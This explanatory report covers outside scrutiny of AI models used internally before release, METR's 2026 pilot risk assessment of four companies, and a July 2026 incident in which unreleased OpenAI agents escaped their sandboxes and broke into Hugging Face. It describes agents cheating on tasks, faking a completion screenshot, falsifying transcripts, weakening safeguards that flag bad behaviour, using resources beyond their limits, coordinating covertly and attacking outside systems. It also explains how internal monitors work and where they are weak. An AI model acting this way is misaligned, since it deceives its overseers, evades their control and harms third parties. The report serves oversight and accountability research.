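# Outside scrutiny of AI models that companies use internally before release

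## What internal deployment is, and how outside testing came to focus on public release

AI companies use their own models heavily. They usually use a new model internally, to write code and run experiments, for weeks or months before any customer can use it, and some models never go on sale. Researchers call this internal deployment. Outside scrutiny of it means that people who do not answer to the company test the model, read the evidence about its risks, or check what the company has written about those risks.

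Until 2026, there was very little outside scrutiny of AI models that companies used internally before release. Companies invited a few organisations to test a model shortly before its launch, and the testers published their findings around the day it went on sale. This timing made sense while the main worry was what customers might do. It makes less sense when companies use their strongest models for research during the first months, give them access to internal code and computers, and use part of that research to build the next model.

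### What sets an internal model apart

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". A model that a company uses internally for six months before releasing it to the public is therefore internally deployed during those six months. The primer distinguishes such a system from the version on sale by its safeguards, who can use it, and what they use it for.

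Developers train a public model to refuse harmful requests and put filters around it, but they can run the same model internally before doing either. They also keep versions known as helpful-only models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An engineer testing whether the company's email filter catches scams, for example, can use a helpful-only model to write sample scams that the public chatbot would refuse to write. This is a good reason to have such a model, but it also gives some employees a tool that the company considers too risky to sell. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, OpenAI had reduced the cyber safeguards on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a stronger unreleased model for a hacking test, as other companies also do.

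Stix and colleagues expect safeguards inside a company to weaken over time, because safeguards often reduce capability and because a company's reputation depends mostly on what customers see. Companies can resist that pressure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as the protections for models in research, and alignment tests and close monitoring as those for internal deployment. These are different kinds of protection from the refusals customers see, so "weaker" accurately describes only some internal safeguards.

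Access to a new model also varies, from all of a company's staff to a few teams or only its leadership, and other AI systems can use it as well. In the ordinary case, someone in the finance department uses the model to fix a spreadsheet, months before anyone at another company can use it. But staff may also be able to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of every request, and an employee who can change it freely could tell the model to put that employee's interests first. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who would notice misuse, so it isn't obvious whether narrow or broad access is safer.

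Stix and colleagues describe internal uses that range from answering an employee's queries to working as a virtual colleague with its own project. At the far end, an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out many-step tasks by itself) monitors the next model's training overnight and, if the run stalls, fixes the fault and restarts it. To do that, it needs to be allowed to change the company's code and use its computers, permissions that customers' chatbots do not have. Automated AI research could also compound, since a better model does better research, and the people in charge could find the work harder to understand or check with each round.

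The April 2025 primer also recommended rules for internal use, but it had to describe much of that use as likely rather than known, because companies had published so little about their own practice. Companies have since published more about how they use models for research.

### How much research the models do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish a research task with no human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The estimates also varied by the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code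 that runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed the tasks they gave to agents, so some of the doubling since March may come from researchers learning what to hand over rather than from better models. The doubling still reflects how much work now passes through agents, which matters more for scrutiny. In October the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent activity per researcher per day, which is possible because one person can run several agents at once.

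All this happened within months. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier instalment published on 6 September under the same main title, that before June its research agents together ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday its researchers put in. People still steered the agents, which spent only a minimal share of their output on high-level planning. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

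Anthropic does this too. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. The loop that Stix and colleagues described has at least begun. OpenAI researchers credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to generate key insights for the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

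### From training to release

The time a model spends in internal use before release varies a lot. Stix and colleagues note that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Meta kept TestGen-LLM, a code-writing system, for internal use on Instagram and Facebook. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep models internal for longer in future, because a company may earn more by using a model that can do a researcher's job than by selling it, and because a company in a race gains by hiding the size of its lead from rivals.

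Only a few outside organisations might examine such models. METR, a nonprofit in California, tests how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. It accepts free access but no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how AI models behave and how they work internally. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and for flaws in their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department.

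OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of when outside evaluators have usually gotten access to a model. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and staff can start trying one out as soon as it is good enough to be useful. Training then continues, partly to make the model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI gave METR its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025. METR worked on it for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR's timeline starts on 10 July, so it doesn't cover whatever OpenAI's staff had done with earlier versions.

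Much can happen before a model's release, as OpenAI's Astra shows. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities on the company's own risk scale. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the number of processors assigned to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, though growth in work on other models offset most of the drop. The company made the evidence public on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, when it still described Astra as an upcoming model. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in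 *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

For some weeks, OpenAI was training and experimenting with Astra, a model it suspected could break into well-defended systems, while customers did not yet have it. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and fairly quickly. A test timed to the launch would have come after the decisions about where Astra could run and who could use it.

### Why a first test at release comes late

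METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, starts by comparing AI models with other products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, and this works because the person at risk is the buyer. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never bought it while it is still on the company's own servers.

A model can be stolen before it is released, because a thief only needs to copy its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Theft is also the hardest danger to remove. Withdrawing a model from sale stops customers misusing it, and ending internal use stops employees misusing it, but the weights can still be stolen. Employees might also secretly use a model for ideological or practical ends that the public would not accept, before anyone outside the company has examined it. Finally,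 the model may misbehave without any human prompting it to. An agent working inside the company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers elsewhere, or persuade people to help it, and some of this could start during training.

The argument for early testing is stronger for some of these risks than for others. Testing can't prevent theft the way good security can, and an early test mostly helps by showing how much there is to protect. The same is largely true of a rogue employee. Timing matters most for misbehaving models, because a tester who finds the problem before the agents get their permissions can still change what happens next. In line with this, METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and also to secure the weights, monitor internal activity, disclose how they manage these risks and protect whistleblowers.

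In January 2025 all of this rested on scenarios. There is now some evidence from the models' own behaviour. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

METR agreed that testing models shortly before launch can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime or the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It thought such tests were probably necessary and did not want companies to stop them. Release greatly increases the number of people able to misuse a model, from a company's staff to anyone with an account. But METR criticised companies and evaluators, including itself, for putting nearly all their effort into these tests and neglecting the earlier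 period of internal use.

### How testing settled on the launch date

Outside testing of AI models before release is only a few years old. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and published its account in March 2023. The public record is sparser after that, and METR's own list of evaluations has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. During 2024, critics complained that the companies endorsed outside evaluation but hardly used it, and that METR had much less access than people in the field assumed. Google DeepMind was a partial exception. Early that year, it gave outside groups a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to test for "a number of weeks", though they could only send the model requests and read its answers.

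METR resumed publishing reports in August 2024 with one on GPT-4o, nearly three months after the model's launch. Its next report, on o1-preview, came out on the day of the model's release. In 2025 METR published six evaluations in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and three more on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without those companies' involvement. By then testing around a launch had become routine, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic.

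According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), the company by default gave outside assessors access to models "intended to be public or production-ready". It gave deeper access when it judged that an evaluation required it. For GPT-5, some testers got versions with fewer safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. This access let assessors look for deception that a model's final answers would not reveal, but OpenAI offered it for models headed for public release.

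Contract terms also gave evaluators who had limited staff and wanted to inform the public good reason to focus on models about to be released. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements, which require assessors to submit any publication for written approval. One excerpt classifies "Non-Public Models" and their outputs as confidential information, defining these models as ones OpenAI has not released to the general public by the date of the proposed publication. Releasing a model therefore removes one of the barriers to publishing a finding about it. If the model is never released, that barrier remains, however serious the finding, unless the company agrees to lift it.

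### How long the testers get

Companies often do not disclose how long outsiders had with a model. The Substack writer miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the cases where they or the evaluators did, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the search and spot-checking the results. These are the clearest of them:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented time |
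|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | about a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI | under a week |
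| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

In July 2026 Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and that the window had shrunk to as little as five days. The lower figure is plausible, since AISI had even less time with Claude Opus 4.6. But none of the windows in the table comes close to five weeks, and METR had only six days with o1-preview as early as September 2024. Canal may have been referring to undisclosed arrangements, or to looser testing in which individual experts probe a model at length (for GPT-4o this lasted about two and a half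 months before launch). The documented windows are short nearly throughout, with a few longer ones in 2025, and show no steady decline from five weeks to five days.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for evaluating most serious risks with most methods. GPT-5 just about meets this, counting from METR's first access to the release, and miclchen found no recent model with a longer documented window. The other models in the table fall well short.

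Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how a short testing window limits outside assessment. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and it declined to give any formal assessment. That same month, METR began the first assessment to cover internal models at several companies.

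## METR's assessment of four companies' internal models, February to March 2026

METR had planned the assessment since the previous autumn. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes the aim of periodically assessing each AI company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its systems, and combining the results into public assessments of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

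The pilot focused on one danger, a "rogue deployment", which is METR's term for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, if a researcher asks an agent to speed up some code and the agent starts extra copies of itself on the company's processors to get more done, those copies are a small rogue deployment if nobody knows they are running. METR wanted to know whether agents inside the four companies could start a rogue deployment, whether they might try, and how hard it would be for the company to find and shut it down.

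### How the exercise worked

Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. When an agent submits a wrong result, the result alone often doesn't show whether the error was an honest mistake. The unedited reasoning can show that the agent submitted the result despite having identified the error.

The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used AI, how they monitored it, and how fast the technology was progressing. Some of this information is now public. Google reported that its staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter post that urges the US Congress to make such assessments mandatory. Anthropic reported that AI wrote a large percentage of its code, and that its researchers had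 shifted towards reviewing and directing agents.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report from that information, its own tests and published documents. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR describes this as notice, not a request for approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information after hearing their comments.

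### Why METR assessed companies and not single models

Tests of a model can measure its abilities and tendencies, but whether it could misbehave without being caught or stopped depends on the company's security. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, illustrates this with the companies' rules on access to model weights. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had none that the presenter, Rob Wiblin, knew of. An agent trying to copy its own weights would therefore have to persuade a second person at Anthropic and OpenAI but possibly not at the other two, a difference that testing the model alone would not show.

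Companies also use AI models to monitor other AI models. An assessment of one model at its launch would cover neither the monitoring model, which may be older or cheaper, nor any work that isn't monitored.

METR also had reasons not to tie the exercise to a release. Internal agents can do harm long before a launch, and a fixed window let METR study four companies over the same month, whether or not any of them was about to release a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, calls periodic assessment of a company much more promising for judging misalignment risk than the current standard of assessing one model when it goes on sale. METR also says its broad access allowed it to put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

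This approach has two drawbacks. A snapshot goes out of date, and this one was published nine weeks after the assessment window ended. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October, so findings from March are a poor guide to the autumn. Also, no launch depended on the result, so a bad finding didn't delay anything, whereas a company that gets a bad result in a pre-release evaluation can at least postpone the release.

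### Means: long software tasks, poor judgment

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means using four of its own benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), two from other sources, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to figuring out how to mimic sunlight.

The agents did best at software. According to 80,000 Hours, the most capable models completed almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, including some that would take a human professional 10 or 20 hours. METR found agents completing projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. In one of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. This is a lot of work, but the agent can check its progress by comparing what the two programs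 do.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept off general sale. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. METR was running out of tasks of this length. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has not said whether Mythos Preview was one of the models Anthropic shared for the pilot, so this figure shows what models of the time could do but may not be a result of the pilot.

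Agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in four runs. Keeping a rogue deployment running looks more like this task than like rewriting a program. The agent gets few clear signals that a step has worked, and a single mistake in a billing record or log can expose the deployment.

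### Motive: cheating on hard tasks

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. On the hardest evaluation tasks, cheating occurred in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed, according to METR's figure in the newsletter post, so the scores alone overstated the agents' abilities. On one programming task, once METR had made it hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. Companies publish much lower rates for their models. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, since cheating becomes very common only when a task is extremely hard or impossible.

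METR also compiled a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of its 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. One agent faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was finished. Another came across the correct answer by accident, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the company had applied it.

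Of the 44 incidents, 24 came from public documents, 18 from METR's own tests of the shared models, and only two from the companies' private reports. METR chose the 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Anthropic's system cards (the documents a developer publishes about a model's tests and behaviour) supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents, but this may only mean that Anthropic writes longer system cards, so the count is not a ranking of companies. It also can't be used to calculate a rate, because METR doesn't say how many tasks agents completed without incident. METR says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies did not report or did not notice.

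Computing power links cheating on a test to a motive for a rogue deployment. Agents usually have a limited amount of it, and an agent trained hard to finish its task has a reason to get around that limit. In the closest case that 80,000 Hours reports, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Opus noted that only its output would be scored, then found and used a different model that someone was offering free online.

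This is a motive for taking resources to finish a job, but it is weaker evidence that an agent would want to keep running afterwards. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. It put little weight on those scenarios or on the benchmarks that try to measure a model's inclination to misbehave.

### Opportunity: permissions and monitoring

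Agents inside the companies often had permissions similar to those of human employees. According to the newsletter post, METR was not aware of any company that strictly required humans to oversee what the agents did. That left monitoring as the main check on the agents.

METR concluded that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads their reasoning has a good chance of seeing a plan to misbehave. None of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. METR based this partly on information about how the companies had built their models. It also tested how well models did on four benchmarks without any written reasoning.

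Part of the case depended on the companies' statements to METR that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might have taught a model to write reassuring text that had little to do with what it was going to do. METR's experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be are a partial check, but an outsider can't easily verify what happened in training.

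The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but caught many real instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its internal monitoring found serious weaknesses, but judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit. No other company had yet invited an outsider to run such a test, so the finding is not evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than the others'.

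### Small rogue deployments were plausible, robust ones were not

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. An agent could use roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. 80,000 Hours left out "plausibly" and reported that models at all four companies could now start such deployments. METR catalogued no rogue deployment that lasted, and the worst incidents it found only approached the severity that a minimal one would have required.

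METR also concluded that the agents could not make such a rogue deployment highly robust. They could not have hidden a sizable one from an active investigation, or kept it going once the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were limited more by their own poor judgment than by the companies' security, and companies are working hard to improve that judgment. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

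The reassurance also depends on a company choosing to investigate. An agent that can't survive an investigation may still last for a while if nobody has a reason to start one.

### What the companies could remove

METR disclosed the terms of the pilot along with its results, and wrote that it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability. The terms were better in one respect than those of some earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit its evaluation reports for review and approval. In the pilot, companies could object to METR's overall conclusion, but they had no right to approve the industry-level report.

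Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. METR stated at the start of the report that the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked, but it acknowledged that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note.

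Those details supported METR's claims, so removing them probably didn't make the findings look worse than they were. But readers have less evidence than METR had, and they can't tell where the gaps are. The company had more control over one later review and less over another. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it made no redactions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

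METR also acknowledged that it relies on good working relations with the companies, and that this influenced both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

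A reader commenting below METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary exercise. METR takes no payment for this work, but a company that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one. METR still criticised a participant in public. On 8 May, less than two weeks before the pilot's results came out, it published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

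### What readers can infer when participants could leave unseen

The most unusual term let a company withdraw without METR revealing that it had taken part. A company could do this for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information. Companies decided whether to approve that release after METR had prepared the private reports, so a company could have seen METR's findings about it before deciding whether to stay.

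Readers can't treat the four participants as a fair sample of the industry, or even of the companies that began the pilot. If six companies had started, and the two with the weakest monitoring had withdrawn after reading their private reports, the public report would still name four participants and look much as it does now. There is no public evidence that this happened.

Outsiders can't learn much from a company's absence from the report. xAI, for example, may have declined, withdrawn, or never been invited. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists Amazon among the companies that have run pilot projects with METR on assessing frontier risks, but Amazon is not one of the four in the report. The most likely explanation may be that Amazon took part in a separate project, but the terms of the pilot prevent outsiders from checking.

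METR's conclusion that small rogue deployments are plausible stands even if companies with embarrassing results silently left, because including them would make such deployments look more plausible. The finding that agents couldn't make a deployment robust is harder to extend beyond the four companies. It partly carries over because it depends on weaknesses in the models, which less capable models would probably share. But a company with poor logs and nobody assigned to investigate would be easier to fool, and METR's results don't show how many such companies there are.

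Offering the exit may still have been reasonable. The process had no established template, and companies could not know in advance what METR would find or what the report would look like. Without a way out, some of the four might have refused to start, and the public would have learned less. The newsletter post lists the silent exit among the pilot's limitations but attributes it to voluntary cooperation rather than METR's design, and calls for Congress to require the cooperation that METR had to request. An easier fix would be for METR to publish how many companies started and how many finished, without naming the ones that left, although people might guess the names because there are so few companies at the frontier.

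Even for the four companies that stayed, readers depend on METR's judgment more for some kinds of evidence than for others. They can check much of the evidence on motive, because METR published transcripts from its own tests and links to the other incidents. The evidence on opportunity comes largely from what companies told METR in private. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work on the report with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, later argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She wrote that outsiders will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. She added that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She was writing in a personal capacity and about third-party investigations in general,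 but the pilot's unmarked redactions fall short of her standard. METR wrote that future assessments should have clearer rules on what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### No second round by late November 2026

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, and in May 80,000 Hours expected a repeat later in the year with any company willing to take part. As of 20 November 2026, METR had not published a second assessment of several companies, though one could be under way unannounced. On that date, its website listed two risk assessment exercises, the pilot and METR's August to October stay at Anthropic alone. In the autumn, METR also posted about a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

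METR updated part of the evidence on means on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on how well AI models can do AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also warned that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. They tested public models, so their results do not cover models that the companies had not yet released.

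## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model

Less than two months after METR published its pilot, OpenAI, one of the four companies in it, was testing how well its models could hack. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, several hundred of the agents taking the test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products and made the models less likely to refuse. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they escaped and found each other on a message board they had improvised on one of OpenAI's internal services.

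In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model. OpenAI had trained this prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sold to customers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the prototype a "pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the prototype was for internal research only and that the company had never intended to release it. An evaluation tied to a public launch would therefore never have been required for this model.

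The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of its computers, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

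### Who knew what, and when

The dates below follow OpenAI's technical report and its public updates and, for events on its own side, Hugging Face's account.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first request for help on the internal service | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet by a forbidden route | An OpenAI team sees some of this at around the same time |
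| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service, rebuild it and let testing resume | OpenAI's responders, but their leaders don't grasp the importance of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they are |
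| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows of the link |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, still unaware of the link |
| 20 July | The two companies match stolen credentials | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role, with a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive | The public |
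| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds four accounts on other services and names its outside investigators | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public |

Other accounts differ on the timing. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. The Decoder reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, while noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives four and a half days. The shorter figure fits the break-in itself, because Hugging Face described the agents moving through its systems "over a weekend" and 11 July was a Saturday. The longer figure probably includes the agents' preparations on other services, which began on 9 July.

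OpenAI announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion into its systems, ended it and told the public. OpenAI connected the two events only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected.

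Hugging Face could not tell where the attack came from. It wondered whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without any, but did not mention the possibility of an unreleased model inside an AI company. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the kind of safeguards that OpenAI had lifted for the attacking agents blocked their requests, so they used an open model instead.

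The list of affected parties grew after the first disclosure. On 21 July OpenAI named only Hugging Face. On 28 July it added four accounts on four other services, plus a few accounts that its models had accessed during other tests. The August report added that agents had kept stolen material in one user's account at an unnamed company and had taken over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. It also disclosed that a second internal-only model had helped attack OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release.

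### What outsiders had seen of the prototype

No public record shows that anyone outside OpenAI tested the prototype or knew about it before July. The only users OpenAI mentions are a small number of its staff, who used the model for research. METR's pilot covered OpenAI's most capable internal models, but it ended on 16 March. OpenAI was still training the prototype after agents began using the message board in May. METR may have seen an earlier version, though neither its report nor OpenAI's mentions one.

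The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind 5% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI cited the results in its July disclosure. The public apparently had no independent evidence about the model behind the other 95%.

Even OpenAI had some trouble keeping track of its internal models. By 23 July its staff had reported that everything running on the prototype's family of models was shut down. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from that family still in use and shut it down. An outside evaluator working from the company's list of models would also have missed it.

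### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in several outside parties after the incident. One was the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done. This validation is hard for an outsider to assess because OpenAI's outside lawyers had retained CrowdStrike to assist them, and OpenAI did not specify which findings CrowdStrike had checked.

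METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their own report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the report's length as 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and read agents' raw chains of thought. For the analysis, they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

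OpenAI had initially planned only one two-day visit, during which the investigators received about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To learn how much this selection left out, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could identify which agent wrote the message in only three of 15 cases involving the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple text search. The agents in the combined set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because most of their transcripts had small gaps, the investigators estimated that the transcripts contained a bit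 over 90% of the activity.

This illustrates why an evaluator must be able to check a company's selection of evidence. Wijk and colleagues could do so only because they had a nearly complete copy of the message board to compare with the transcripts. The additional transcripts also changed their findings. On the third visit, they learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsifications, all of them small and obvious tests.

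The investigators also could not query the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, and the quality of the company's response, so the investigators did not assess the 27 June decision to let the tests continue, although it fell within their dates. OpenAI's report gives no reason for that decision.

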